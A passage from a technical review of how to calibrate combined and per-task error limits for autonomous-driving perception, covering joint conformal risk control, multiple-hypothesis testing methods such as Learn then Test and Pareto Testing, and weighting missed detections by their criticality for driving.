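Bad weather alone may not produce much overlap. Suppose it rains in 10% of frames, and each task fails in 11% of rainy frames and 1% of the others, which averages 2%. If the failures are otherwise independent, the any-miss rate is 5.6%, hardly lower than if each task failed independently in 2% of all frames. Overlap becomes substantial when there are some frames in which every task almost always fails. If low sun blinds the camera in 1% of frames, making every task fail, and each task fails independently in 1% of the rest, the any-miss rate is 3.9%.

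But a vehicle should probably recognise a blinded camera by other means and slow down. If the developer then excludes those frames from the conditions the bound covers, most of the benefit of calibrating the combined error directly is lost. If the frames remain, each counts as a single failure, even though a vehicle that can detect neither pedestrians nor traffic lights is in more danger than one that has lost only the lane lines.

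Joint calibration can also reassign error budget that one task doesn't use. In the photograph test by Andéol and colleagues, a joint rule could have given the unused classification budget to localization, whether or not the two errors occurred together.

The saving is much larger for the pooled miss rate. If each task misses 6% of its objects, and that rate doesn't depend on how many objects a frame contains, the pooled rate is also 6%. A developer who relied on divided budgets would have to hold each task to 2%, because the pooled rate is only guaranteed to stay within the sum of the tasks' limits. Joint calibration would accept 6% for each, even if no two tasks ever failed together. For the weighted rate, separate limits of 6% already guarantee a combined 6%, so joint calibration only adds the freedom to trade misses in one task for misses in another. The pooled rate benefits most reliably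 from joint calibration, but it can also hide a complete failure of one task.

### Do tasks fail in the same frames?

The best numbers come from experiments by Wen and colleagues, which did not involve driving. One method they compared sets the same failure rate for every target, chosen so that 10% of examples would contain at least one failure if the failures were independent. A measured rate below 10% therefore indicates that failures overlap more often than independent failures would. In each case below, the separate rates add up to about 10.4%.

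| What the intervals had to contain | Examples with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| Three synthetic targets with independent noise | 10.0% |
| Three synthetic targets with correlated noise | 8.1% |
| Four measures of MRI image quality | 7.4% |
| Classifier outputs for five knee abnormalities | 6.6% |

The failures for the five abnormalities overlap as much as they would if nearly half of them were common to all five. The overlap did not shrink at lower error rates. When the separate rates added up to 5.1%, only 3.0% of images contained a failure. Wen and colleagues suggest that correlated errors may be the reason but did not test this. If failures in three perception tasks overlapped to the same degree, a 6% budget for the combined error would allow each task a failure rate of about 2.9% instead of 2%.

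That comparison is optimistic because the five outputs come from the last layer of one network, so a poor reconstruction can shift them all. Pedestrians and lane lines occupy different parts of an image, and detectors miss them for partly different reasons, such as dark clothing or worn paint. Localization and classification errors overlapped less in the test by Andéol and colleagues, where overlap reduced the summed error rate of 17.4% by only 2.0 points.

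The language pipeline's result mainly reflects one weak stage, so it is weaker evidence for overlap than it first appears. With separate calibration, every failure fell in the fifth of sentences where the name-finding stage was least confident, and only 30% of those sentences passed. But that stage alone passed 86.0% of test sentences, about the same as the 86.5% for the whole pipeline, so the other two stages added hardly any failures of their own.

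Driving tasks that share a network may fail together, because damage to the common features affects every output. The available comparisons don't test this. Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification in Semantic Segmentation*, trained one network with a shared encoder to classify pixels and estimate depth in Cityscapes street scenes. It did slightly worse on both tasks than two separate networks, with an average IoU over classes of 0.738 instead of 0.772 and a depth error of 7.54 instead of 7.45. These separate averages can't show whether the errors occur in the same images.

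A researcher could easily count joint failures by running existing networks on BDD100K images labelled for vehicles, lane lines and drivable area, and recording which tasks fail in each image. Until someone does this, we won't know how much joint calibration would help in driving.

### How a good total can hide a weak task

An any-miss limit of 6% prevents any single task from failing in more than 6% of frames, but it allows one task to cause nearly all of those failures. The pedestrian detector might fail in 5.5% of frames while the other tasks hardly ever fail. A developer who would never have accepted 5.5% for pedestrians could approve the system because the combined rate is within the limit.

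Wen and colleagues found such an imbalance in their test with four measures of image quality. The method that scales scores by a predicted range met the joint target, but its intervals for one measure were far too wide and almost always right, while those for another were right much less often. Ranking the scores made these success rates much more even. On a vehicle, however, ranks keep the tasks balanced only if the development frames are about as hard for each task as the frames on the road. If pedestrians are harder to see on the road than in the development data, the pedestrian detector will use more than its share of the limit.

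A pooled limit can also hide a high miss rate in one task that no threshold can fix. Suppose each frame has 10 road users and 10 stretches of lane line, and the detector misses at least 11% of the road users at every threshold. If the lane task finds every stretch, the pooled rate can be as low as 5.5%. A developer with enough calibration frames could then certify a pooled limit of 6%, even though no threshold would allow a limit below 11% for road users alone.

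The obvious remedy is to add a limit for each task that needs one, and this takes no extra calibration data. The developer calibrates the joint limit along the path and gets a position $\hat t$. Separately, the developer calibrates task $k$ to its own limit and gets a threshold $\hat\tau_k$. The vehicle then uses the lower of the two:

$$\tau_k = \min\{\tau_k(\hat t),\, \hat\tau_k\}.$$

For example, the joint limit might require a pedestrian threshold of 0.28, while a separate 1% limit for pedestrians requires 0.09. The vehicle uses 0.09 for pedestrians and keeps the jointly calibrated thresholds for the other tasks. Both expectation guarantees hold, because lowering a threshold never raises the task's loss or the combined loss. Both can use the same calibration frames without any correction, since each guarantee bounds only its own average loss. With high-probability guarantees, the chances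 of each one failing would add up.

This adds some extra caution. At a threshold of 0.09, the pedestrian detector misses less than the joint calibration assumed, so part of the 6% goes unused. The developer can recover much of it by using development frames to find a pedestrian threshold that should meet the 1% limit, starting the path there, and mainly moving the other two thresholds. A joint limit is useful only if the separate limits add up to more than it allows. A joint limit of 6% is therefore useful alongside separate limits of 1%, 4% and 4%, but not alongside limits of 1%, 2% and 3%, which already guarantee the total for all-or-nothing losses.

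Another way to address the concealment problem is to trace the combined error back to the tasks that caused it. When tasks run in parallel, this only requires recording which ones failed in each calibration frame. Tracing the error is harder when one task feeds the next, because a wrong traffic-light colour may come from the colour reader or from a badly placed bounding box.

*Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2026) separates how much each stage contributes to the combined error when both stages predict numbers. In one example, a first model predicts demand for new cars from semiconductor prices, and a second predicts used-car prices from that demand. Suppose the true price is 100, and the second model predicts 97 from the true demand but 92 from the predicted demand. Of the total error of 8, the second stage accounts for 3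 and the first stage for 5. The method needs the true intermediate value, which for traffic lights would be the labelled position of each light.

Zhang and colleagues built prediction intervals from the two parts and tested them on synthetic, supply-chain and stock-market data, so the method would need adapting to missed detections. Engineers can use it to find which stage to improve, but finding the weak stage does not limit how often that stage fails. After they retrain that stage, the developer has to recalibrate the combined loss, which may also change the thresholds of tasks they did not modify.

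## The case for choosing all thresholds together by search and test

Calibrating the combined error along a path leaves only one number to tune, but the developer has to decide beforehand how the thresholds move together. A poorly chosen path causes more false alarms than are necessary to meet the error limit. The developer can instead vary each threshold freely and search for the combination with the fewest false alarms that meets the error limits for the whole system and for each task. With unlimited data, this would clearly be the best way to choose thresholds. With a limited number of labelled frames, however, the more combinations a developer tries, the more evidence is needed to show that the chosen one meets the limits.

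### The optimization problem

Let $M_k(\tau_k)$ be the miss rate of task $k$ at threshold $\tau_k$, and $F_k(\tau_k)$ its false alarms per frame. If the system limit applies to the weighted miss rate, the developer wants to solve

$$\min_{\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K} \; \sum_{k} F_k(\tau_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k} w_k M_k(\tau_k) \le \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad M_k(\tau_k) \le \alpha_k \text{ for every } k.$$

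The solution sets the thresholds so that avoiding one more weighted miss would add the same number of false alarms in every task. Suppose instead that it would add 200 in the pedestrian task and 50 in the lane task. The developer can then raise the pedestrian threshold slightly and lower the lane threshold just enough to keep the weighted miss rate unchanged, which saves 150 false alarms for each weighted miss moved from the lane task to the pedestrian task. Such swaps stop helping only when the two numbers are equal.

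To derive this, write $F_k(m_k)$ for the false alarms of task $k$ when its miss rate is $m_k$, and assume that each curve is smooth and falls ever more slowly as $m_k$ grows. Give the system limit a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and each task's own limit a multiplier $\mu_k \ge 0$. At the optimum, $F_k'(m_k) + \lambda w_k + \mu_k = 0$, so

$$\frac{-F_k'(m_k)}{w_k} = \lambda + \frac{\mu_k}{w_k}.$$

The left side is how much the objective worsens when one more weighted miss is avoided in task $k$. The multiplier $\mu_k$ is zero unless the task's own limit binds, so this amount equals $\lambda$ for every task whose limit doesn't bind and is at least $\lambda$ for the others. With equal weights and no task limits, this is the condition that gave the best shares of a divided budget.

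Suppose pedestrians have a weight of 1/2, and traffic lights and lane lines have a weight of 1/4 each. At a miss rate of $m$, the pedestrian detector produces $0.08/m$ false alarms per frame, and the other two detectors produce $0.01/m$ each. All the settings below have a weighted miss rate of 3%. The last column lists the prices in the same order as the tasks.

| Setting | Pedestrians | Traffic lights | Lane lines | False alarms per frame | False alarms per weighted miss avoided |
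|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same miss rate for every task | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3.33 | 178, 44, 44 |
| Best without task limits | 4% | 2% | 2% | 3.00 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Best with pedestrians limited to 2% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 4.50 | 400, 25, 25 |
| Best with traffic lights also limited to 3% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 4.53 | 400, 44, 16 |

Without task limits, the optimum has 10% fewer false alarms, but pedestrians have the highest miss rate because they are the hardest to detect. Limiting the pedestrian miss rate to 2% prevents this, but the miss rates of the other tasks then double at the optimum, because the weighted limit allows more misses on those tasks. A developer who adds a limit for one task should therefore check whether the others need limits too.

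The number of extra false alarms needed to lower the any-miss rate depends on which failures coincide, because the rate is not a sum over tasks. Lowering the traffic-light threshold removes a frame from the count only if no other task fails in it. If other tasks fail in three quarters of the frames where the lower threshold would fix a traffic-light failure, each frame removed from the count adds four times as many false alarms as it would if traffic-light failures always occurred alone.

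### Why the best-looking setting is not safe

Real trade-off curves are uneven, and developers know them only from data. If developers try many threshold combinations on the calibration frames and install the one with the fewest false alarms among those that meet the limits, the search favours combinations that happened to do well on those frames. With 1,000 frames and a 6% budget, a combination passes the conformal rule if it fails in at most 59 frames. A combination with a true any-miss rate of 8% passes by luck about 0.7% of the time, so about seven of 1,000 unrelated combinations of this kind would pass. The results of neighbouring combinations are closely related, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

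The proof of conformal risk control also does not hold when several thresholds are free. It requires that the chosen threshold is never higher than the one a developer would choose if the new frame were labelled too. But adding that frame can raise the best pedestrian threshold while lowering the best lane threshold, so neither set of thresholds is more cautious than the other.

Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, using a language model in which three thresholds determined how much computation to skip. They picked the setting that used the least computation while keeping lost accuracy within a 5% limit on the calibration data. The true loss exceeded that limit in more than the allowed 10% of random splits.

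### Learn then Test

A remedy is to treat each setting as a hypothesis that needs evidence. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe the general procedure, which in the case of several perception tasks works as follows:

1. The developer lists $N$ candidate settings, each with one threshold per task, without looking at the calibration frames.
2. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that the setting breaks at least one of the limits.
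3. For each limit, the developer computes a p-value, which bounds the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were above the limit. With an all-or-nothing loss, it is the probability that a binomial count with $n$ trials and success probability $\alpha$ is no larger than the observed number of failures.
4. The candidate's p-value is the largest of these.
5. The candidate passes if its p-value is at most $\delta/N$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of error. This is a Bonferroni correction for the number of candidates.
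6. The developer installs the passing candidate with the fewest false alarms.

If a setting has 40 failures in 1,000 frames, its p-value for a 6% limit is about 0.003. With $\delta = 5\%$, that is well below the 0.05 cutoff for a single candidate, but with 1,000 candidates the p-value must be at most 0.00005.

If the calibration frames are independent draws from one source, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over calibration sets, every passing candidate meets every limit. The developer can therefore compare the passing candidates' false alarms on the same frames without weakening the guarantee. If no candidate passes, the procedure returns nothing.

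Adding limits requires no further correction. A setting that breaks the pedestrian limit can pass only if its pedestrian p-value is small, which happens with probability at most $\delta/N$, however many other limits there are.

The losses don't have to fall as a threshold falls, either. For a graded loss between 0 and 1 with a calibration average of $\hat R$, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the p-value

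$$p = \min\Big\{ e^{-n\,h(\min(\hat R,\alpha),\,\alpha)},\; e \cdot P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le \lceil n\hat R \rceil\big) \Big\}, \qquad h(a,b) = a\ln\tfrac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\tfrac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The same test can therefore limit missed pedestrians, the share of false alarms among reported objects, and one minus the IoU of lane lines, which the standard conformal rule cannot bound.

Their main example used one detector with three thresholds, one each for keeping an object, outlining its pixels and listing its possible classes. They searched 6,250 threshold combinations on 3,000 COCO photographs at 90% confidence. The limits were 50% for objects missed or misclassified, 50% for one minus the average IoU, and 75% for a class error that also counts spurious objects. Over 1,000 random splits, the class error came close to its limit and the other two stayed well below theirs, because the selection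 rule prioritized small class sets. The method works with three interacting thresholds, though these limits are several times larger than the budgets in driving research.

### What the search costs

The smallest usable calibration set shows the cost of the correction. If a candidate has no failures in $n$ frames, its p-value is $(1-\alpha)^n$, for graded losses as well, so it can pass only if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)} .$$

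With an any-miss budget of 6% and 95% confidence, a single candidate needs 49 frames without a failure. With 1,000 candidates and the Bonferroni correction, each needs 161. A million candidates would raise this to only 272, because the required number of frames grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, $N$.

No useful detector is free of failures, so the number of failures that the test permits matters more in practice:

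| Calibration frames | Expectation guarantee, one setting | 95% confidence, one candidate | 95% confidence, 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest frames, with no failures | 16 | 49 | 161 |
| Failures allowed in 1,000 frames | 5.9% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Failures allowed in 10,000 frames | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5.1% |

The Bonferroni correction for a large search can easily add more false alarms than the search removes. In the example above, the best setting had 10% fewer false alarms than equal miss rates did. If false alarms vary inversely with the permitted error rate, as they do there, cutting that rate from 4.7% to 3.2% raises false alarms by 47%. With 10,000 frames, the correction raises them by only about 10%, so the two effects roughly cancel. A large search with this correction is worthwhile only when the developer has a lot of data or a poor starting point.

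### Testing fewer candidates

If the developer puts the candidates in order before seeing the calibration frames, the correction is unnecessary. In fixed-sequence testing, the developer tests them one after another at the full level $\delta$ and stops at the first that doesn't pass. The first candidate in the list that breaks a limit passes with a probability of at most $\delta$. Later candidates are tested only if it passes, so the probability of accepting any bad candidate is also at most $\delta$. Applied to a path of thresholds, from the most permissive setting to the strictest, this method gives the joint calibration of the previous section a high-probability guarantee.

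Patel and Jung use fixed-sequence testing in driving, with a detector that finds cars in lidar data. They choose one uncertainty threshold for each operating condition, but they limit the share of detections that are wrong rather than the missed-detection rate. That share can rise with a stricter threshold, which may remove a correct detection and keep a wrong one. If the strictest candidate threshold doesn't pass the test, they set no threshold for that condition.

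With several free thresholds there is no natural order, and Pareto Testing, the method of Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues, learns one from data:

1. Split the labelled frames into a search set and a test set.
2. On the search set, measure every error rate and the number of false alarms for each candidate.
3. Discard each candidate that another one beats on every measure. The remaining candidates form the Pareto frontier.
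4. Sort the frontier by p-value on the search set, with the safest candidate first.
5. Test the candidates in that order on the test set, and stop at the first that doesn't pass.
6. Install the passing candidate with the fewest false alarms.

If each task's miss rate counts as a separate measure, step 3 discards nothing, because every setting of the perception thresholds lies on the frontier. A setting with fewer false alarms than another must have at least one higher threshold, and that task will normally miss more. Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out the same effect in a similar problem in *MultiRisk*. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues offer an optional reduction that avoids the problem by comparing candidates only on their largest p-value and their false alarms. The remaining list then runs from the safest setting to the riskiest, and each setting has fewer false alarms than the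 one before.

They tested the method on BERT, a small language model, with five text-classification tasks and a grid of 6,480 settings. At 90% confidence, Pareto Testing found settings that needed less computation than those found by the other methods with guarantees, for every task and every limit tested on lost accuracy, from 2.5% to 20%. In one test with two limits, the limit on average accuracy determined the result while it was tight. Once they relaxed it, a 15% limit on the loss for the worst class determined the result instead. This matches the multiplier argument, in which only binding limits affect the optimum. An optimizer that tried only 50 settings instead of the full grid did reasonably well. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) applies Pareto Testing to locating several sound sources at once, a task closer to perception.

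Splitting the data also makes the test stricter, because it leaves fewer frames for testing. If half of 1,000 frames go to the search, the first candidate can fail in at most 21 of the other 500, or 4.2%, and still pass. That is more than the 3.2% allowed under Bonferroni but less than the 4.7% allowed when all 1,000 are used for testing. A developer who already has labelled development frames can search on those and keep the whole calibration set for testing.

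### Certifying a single winner

A developer can instead test only the winner of the search. The number of candidates then doesn't affect the test, but there is no second choice if the winner fails, so the winner needs a safety margin. With 1,000 frames and 47 permitted failures, a setting with a true any-miss rate of 4% passes about 88% of the time, and one at 4.7% passes only about half the time.

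In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this design for a chain of three language models. The cheapest model answers a question if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the question on. For each benchmark, they built candidate settings on 255 questions, picked the most cost-efficient on 1,000 others, and certified each stage on 318 to 384 fresh ones. A stage that accepts $m_k$ wrong answers among $n_k$ questions passes if $(m_k+1)/(n_k+1)$ is within the stage's share of the error budget. If any stage fails, the system uses a fallback.

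The guarantee is weak for a safety case because it limits only the expected error of the whole procedure and counts the error as zero whenever certification fails. Suppose a task has a true miss rate of 4% and a budget of 2%. With 200 certification frames and an all-or-nothing loss, it passes certification about 4% of the time. It therefore adds 4% of 4%, or 0.16%, to the expected error, which is well within the budget. Yet every vehicle that received this setting would miss twice as much as allowed. A developer can avoid this by certifying the selected setting with the p-value from Learn then Test.

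With a total budget of 45%, all the stages passed on three question-answering benchmarks. Wrong accepted answers made up 16.7%, 23.7% and 35.0% of the test questions. A single certificate for the whole chain gave rates 1.3 to 2.0 points higher, but that is a difference of four to six questions out of 300 per benchmark. The middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate than the certified chain on all three benchmarks.

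The separate certificates do show which stage failed. At a 25% budget on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the corrected error rates added up to only 18.2%. The system still failed certification because the last stage's rate was 3.12%, above its 3.07% share of the budget. Fixed shares can reject a system whose total is well within the limit, and the developer then needs fresh data to try a different division.

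### Charging each failed frame to one task

In that chain, at most one model gives the accepted answer, so the stages' error contributions add up exactly to the total. For perception tasks, the sum of the miss rates is only an upper limit on the any-miss rate. But a developer can make the sum exact by counting each failed frame only against the first task that failed in a fixed order, for example pedestrians, then traffic lights, then lane lines.

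MultiRisk, the method of Joshi and colleagues, can calibrate thresholds under this kind of accounting. They developed it for language-model outputs that pass through several filters, where the first filter triggered determines the response. The method sets the thresholds in order of priority. It keeps the expected loss attributed to each filter within that filter's limit, provided that the examples are exchangeable and the most permissive thresholds meet every limit.

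With 1,000 frames and a 2% budget for each perception task, the procedure would be roughly as follows. The developer lowers the pedestrian threshold until at most 19 frames contain a pedestrian failure. The developer then sets the traffic-light threshold so that the traffic-light detector fails in at most 19 frames where the pedestrian detector doesn't. If it also fails in 10 of the frames already counted as pedestrian failures, it may fail in 29 frames in total, whereas an equally divided budget would allow 19. The developer sets the lane threshold in the same way, and the any-miss rate stays within 6%.

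The full algorithm is slightly more cautious. A threshold fitted to the calibration frames treats the new frame differently from the others, as in the chain of steps inside an object detector. MultiRisk therefore recomputes the earlier thresholds when it sets a later one, using budgets reduced by small multiples of $V/(n+1)$, where $V$ is the range of possible costs. This is safe only if the minimum possible cost is zero, as it was in the experiment by Joshi and colleagues. The paper also allows a higher minimum, but then one inequality in the proof can fail. For example, with a constant cost of 1, calibration scores of 2 to 10, a new score of 1 and a 20% budget, the rule gives a threshold of 9, but the proof requires at most 8.

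The experiment applied two harmfulness filters and one uncertainty filter to a language model, with 500 calibration and 500 test examples. Averaged over 10 random splits, MultiRisk kept all three risks close to their limits and gave more helpful answers than Learn then Test. Part of that advantage comes from MultiRisk's weaker guarantee, which holds only in expectation, and from the Bonferroni correction in the comparison. A simpler version without the correction performed almost identically, although its error can be arbitrarily large in specially constructed cases.

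The order of the tasks determines how tightly each one is limited. If pedestrians, traffic lights and lane lines come in that order with a budget of 2% each, pedestrian detection may fail in up to 2% of frames, traffic lights in up to 4% and lane lines in up to 6%, because failures in later tasks can count against the budgets of earlier ones. The most dangerous task should therefore come first. The method also doesn't search for the budgets that minimize false alarms, so the developer would have to choose them using development frames. The feasibility condition doesn't hold if a detector never proposes some objects.

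### Spending the budget that remains

A search may end with one path of settings, which a developer then calibrates with the standard conformal rule. That rule usually leaves part of the budget unused, and *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* describes how to use some of the remainder. The calculation adds each possible new example to the calibration set in turn. Each time, it leaves out the examples one by one, applies the standard rule to the rest, and adds up the losses on the examples left out. If the total is below $(n+1)\alpha$, the new rule divides the difference equally among the examples and relaxes the setting as far as these larger allowances permit.

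In an image-classification test with 50 calibration images and a 10% loss budget, 500 rounds of this calculation raised the average loss from 9.1% to 9.9% and shrank the average answer from 19.4 possible labels to 17.0. A single round achieved 10% to 26% of the full gain across the settings tested. The 500 rounds took between 3 and 140 milliseconds per image, depending on the budget. The upper end of that range exceeds the 100 milliseconds a vehicle has for all its processing of each frame at 10 frames a second.

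The improved rule can enforce several limits at once, but only if one ordered parameter controls all the losses. It therefore suits a search along a single path of thresholds rather than a free search over all three. It also requires checking every possible new example, which is easy with 100 image classes but much harder with every possible arrangement of pedestrians, traffic lights and lane lines.

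## The case for counting misses by their effect on driving

With a separate limit for each task, a missed pedestrian can be treated differently from a missed stretch of lane line, but all misses within a task still count the same. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

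A detector can therefore meet a limit on its miss rate and still make the most dangerous misses. Suppose every frame contains ten pedestrians, and in one frame in a hundred, one of them is a child in the vehicle's lane. A detector that misses every such child and nobody else has a miss rate of 0.1% and an any-miss rate of 1%, both below the limits of 2% to 20% typical in research on these methods. The limit can also cause false alarms for little benefit. If a detector misses many distant parked cars, its developer has to lower the threshold until it finds enough of them.

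The alternative is to weight each miss by its criticality, meaning how much it could endanger the vehicle or others.

### Scoring a single miss

Kaul and colleagues score a miss by how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid the missed object. If the object moves at a constant speed, the required deceleration is

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t_r)},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed at which the vehicle closes in on the object, $R$ is the distance between them and $t_r$ is the reaction time, here 0.3 seconds. At 40 km/h, a stopped car 30 metres ahead requires 2.3 m/s², which is moderate braking. At 10 metres, it requires 9.3 m/s², close to the physical limit. The score of a miss is the highest value over all the frames in which the object stays undetected. Objects that could not collide with the vehicle within five seconds score zero.

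They applied this measure, along with measures of steering effort and of speed lost to false alarms, to three detection systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two collections of real driving recordings. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the criticality thresholds. Their counts imply that 76% to 81% of missed cars never required braking of 4 m/s² or more.

One result from the same counts goes against this view. Weighting the misses changed how large the problem looked, but the three systems rank in the same order by critical misses as by all misses, for both cars and trucks on both datasets.

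Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, took an earlier approach, based on the vehicle's planned path. It starts when a monitor detects that perception has failed. The software then generates alternative scenes, for example with a car where the camera reported none, and predicts how each scene would develop. If $A$ is the risk of the planned path in the perceived scene and $B$ its risk in the alternative scene, the failure matters when

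$$P(B > \theta \mid A \le \theta)$$

is high, where $\theta$ is the highest acceptable risk. In 100 hand-designed scenarios in the nuPlan simulator, each with a perception failure, only 24 ended in a collision. The method caught 22 of those and raised 5 false alarms. Two existing methods caught about as many collisions but also raised the alarm in most of the harmless scenarios.

The test assumed that the vehicle had already identified what was wrong. Antonante and colleagues built the alternative scenes by adding a little noise to the true ones. A benchmark of run-time monitors by Salvi and colleagues suggests that detecting a hazardous miss on the road is much harder. Their own monitor caught none of the hazardous misses. One based on a neural network caught about 85% of them, but it also raised needless alarms in 77% of frames. On labelled calibration frames, however, the missing objects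 are known, so a developer can compare the two scenes without a monitor.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, combine object and lane detection in a single safety score from 0 to 1. For objects, the weight of a miss is its criticality times its severity. Criticality falls from nearly 1 when a collision is one second away to nearly 0 at four seconds, and severity comes from statistics on crash injuries. The worst miss counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one. The lane score reflects how far ahead the system detects the lane, how far the detected lane deviates from the real one, and whether it strays into oncoming traffic. The two scores then combine as

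$$S = 1 - \left(\frac{(1-S_{\text{obj}})^5 + (1-S_{\text{lane}})^5}{2}\right)^{1/5}.$$

If object detection is perfect but the lane score is zero, the combined score is 0.13, while a plain average would be 0.5. The combined score therefore stays low when either task fails, whereas a pooled miss rate can still look good. A final adjustment lowers the score if a missed object lies inside a wrongly detected lane, because the vehicle might steer into it.

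Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the score on 159 accident scenarios from the DeepAccident dataset. The average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of reported objects that are real, was 0.974 for objects, but the average safety score was 0.552. In one scene where the system misses a car approaching from the left, F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93 while the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04. Every scenario contained a crash, and the test used statistical models instead of real detectors, so it can't show how often the two kinds of score would diverge in ordinary traffic. The safety score is also not a probability, so a developer cannot enter it into a crash budget.

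Some evidence from simulation links safety-oriented scores to collisions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated vehicle's collision rate had a correlation of 0.699 with mean average precision, the usual accuracy measure, and 0.806 with the standard nuScenes score. The correlation rose to 0.925 with an added term that checks whether each box covers the side of the object facing the vehicle and doesn't place it too far away. Training a driving network with a loss that emphasises the nearest parts of objects reduced its collision rate by nearly 30%. Both additions concern the position of boxes for objects the detector has found, so these results are stronger evidence about misplaced boxes than about missed objects.

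### Misses that last

The harm from a miss also depends on how long it lasts. A tracker links detections over time and predicts where each object has moved, so the planner still has an estimated position for a car that the detector misses in one frame. In the stopped-car example from Salay and colleagues, which Salvi and colleagues reuse, a crash takes 14 misses in a row (1.4 seconds), nine before the tracker drops the car and five after.

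The assurance case by Salvi and colleagues describes this run of misses but does not use it in its calculation. It multiplies the detector's miss rate per frame, about 23%, by the frequency of stopped cars, and counts every miss of a stopped car as a crash. This gives 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour. The earlier calculation, which required 14 misses for a crash, gave 0.008 an hour, though for a different detector and dataset. Counting every miss as a crash errs on the side of safety, but no detector could pass a test that strict.

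A per-frame rate cannot replace the missing calculation. Suppose that a detector misses the stopped car in 5% of frames, and that an approach lasts 55 frames. A thousand approaches then contain 2,750 misses. If these are spread evenly, each approach has two or three and none ends in a crash. If they fall in 50 approaches where the detector never sees the car, 5% of approaches end in a crash. In general, if the miss rate is $p$, an approach has $m$ frames and a crash takes $r$ misses, then

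$$P(\text{crash}) \le \frac{mp}{r},$$

because every crash uses up at least $r$ of the misses. Here the limit is 19.6%, and the per-frame rate alone gives no better one.

The result depends on how likely one miss is to follow another. In the simple model below, the chance of a miss in each frame depends only on the previous frame, and the overall miss rate is always 5%.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average length of a run | Chance of 14 misses in a row during an approach |
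|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent frames) | 1.05 frames | $2 \times 10^{-17}$ |
| 50% | 2 frames | 0.013% |
| 90% | 10 frames | about 6% |

Real misses can last much longer than they would if misses were independent from frame to frame. Kaul and colleagues describe a car in the vehicle's own lane that one system missed for about 16 seconds, or some 160 frames. In another scene, the same system missed the car ahead for 38 frames at two frames a second. They count an object as missed if no box lies within two metres of its centre, so in some long misses the system may have detected the object but misplaced its box.

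A developer can account for runs of misses by calibrating on whole approaches. The loss of an approach is 1 if it contains 14 misses in a row and 0 otherwise. Lowering the threshold only adds matches, so it never lengthens a run of misses. Conformal risk control therefore applies, with approaches in place of frames. With 1,000 labelled approaches, or about 55,000 frames, the smallest limit a developer can certify is about 0.1% of approaches. At the case study's 80 approaches an hour, this limit allows 0.08 crashes an hour.

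This loss should count the detector's misses rather than the objects the tracker loses. A lower threshold also adds false alarms, and the tracker might attach a car's track to one of them and lose the car. The nine-frame allowance helps only with objects that already have a track. A child who steps out from behind a van has no track yet, so five misses might be enough to affect the car's driving.

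### Carrying uncertainty through to the decision

The same perception error can be harmless with one planner and dangerous with another. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, argue that a module's uncertainty has meaning only in relation to the software that uses it. Their method splits the probability of a bad outcome by the type of scene, $z$, and the state of the module, $\ell$:

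$$P(\text{bad outcome}) = \sum_z P(z) \sum_{\ell} P(\ell \mid z)\, P(\text{bad outcome} \mid \ell, z).$$

They estimate the last factor by running the downstream software on recorded data. With that estimate, they can convert a limit on bad outcomes into a limit on how often the module may be in each state.

The formula allows different miss rates in different scenes. Suppose pedestrians are close in 10% of frames, where a miss leads to a bad outcome 20% of the time, and distant in the rest, where a miss does so 0.1% of the time. If bad outcomes are limited to 0.1% of frames and the detector misses close and distant pedestrians equally often, it can miss up to 4.8% of them. If it misses 20% of the distant ones, it can still miss 4.1% of the close ones and stay within the limit, for an overall miss rate of 18.4%. Requiring a 4.8% miss rate everywhere would make the vehicle hardly any safer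 and cause many more false alarms.

Deglurkar and colleagues tested the effects of unreliable confidence scores and uncertain path predictions, not missed road users. In a system that warns pilots of vehicles on a runway, a simple tracker made larger errors as the detector's confidence scores became less reliable. Two trackers that used the average and spread of recent scores tolerated unreliable scores much better. The driving test used 12,452 examples from nuScenes and varied the uncertainty about another vehicle's future path. One planner kept its distance when uncertainty was high, which made it safer but worse at driving overall. Another, which tended to stay in the middle of its lane, did best at a medium level of uncertainty. So a developer who replaces the planner may have to derive the limits for perception again.

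Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, go further and choose the vehicle's action directly from a calibrated set. In a toy experiment on BDD100K images, one label records whether a person or vehicle is close ahead, whether a vehicle is close on the left, and whether one is close on the right, which gives eight possible states. Conformal prediction produces a set of states that contains the true one in at least $1-\alpha$ of frames, so the guarantee covers all three regions together.

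The planner can stop, turn left, turn right or keep going. For each action $a$, let $\ell_{\text{in}}(a)$ be its highest cost over the states in the set and $\ell_{\text{out}}(a)$ its highest cost over all other states. The rule picks the action with the lowest value of

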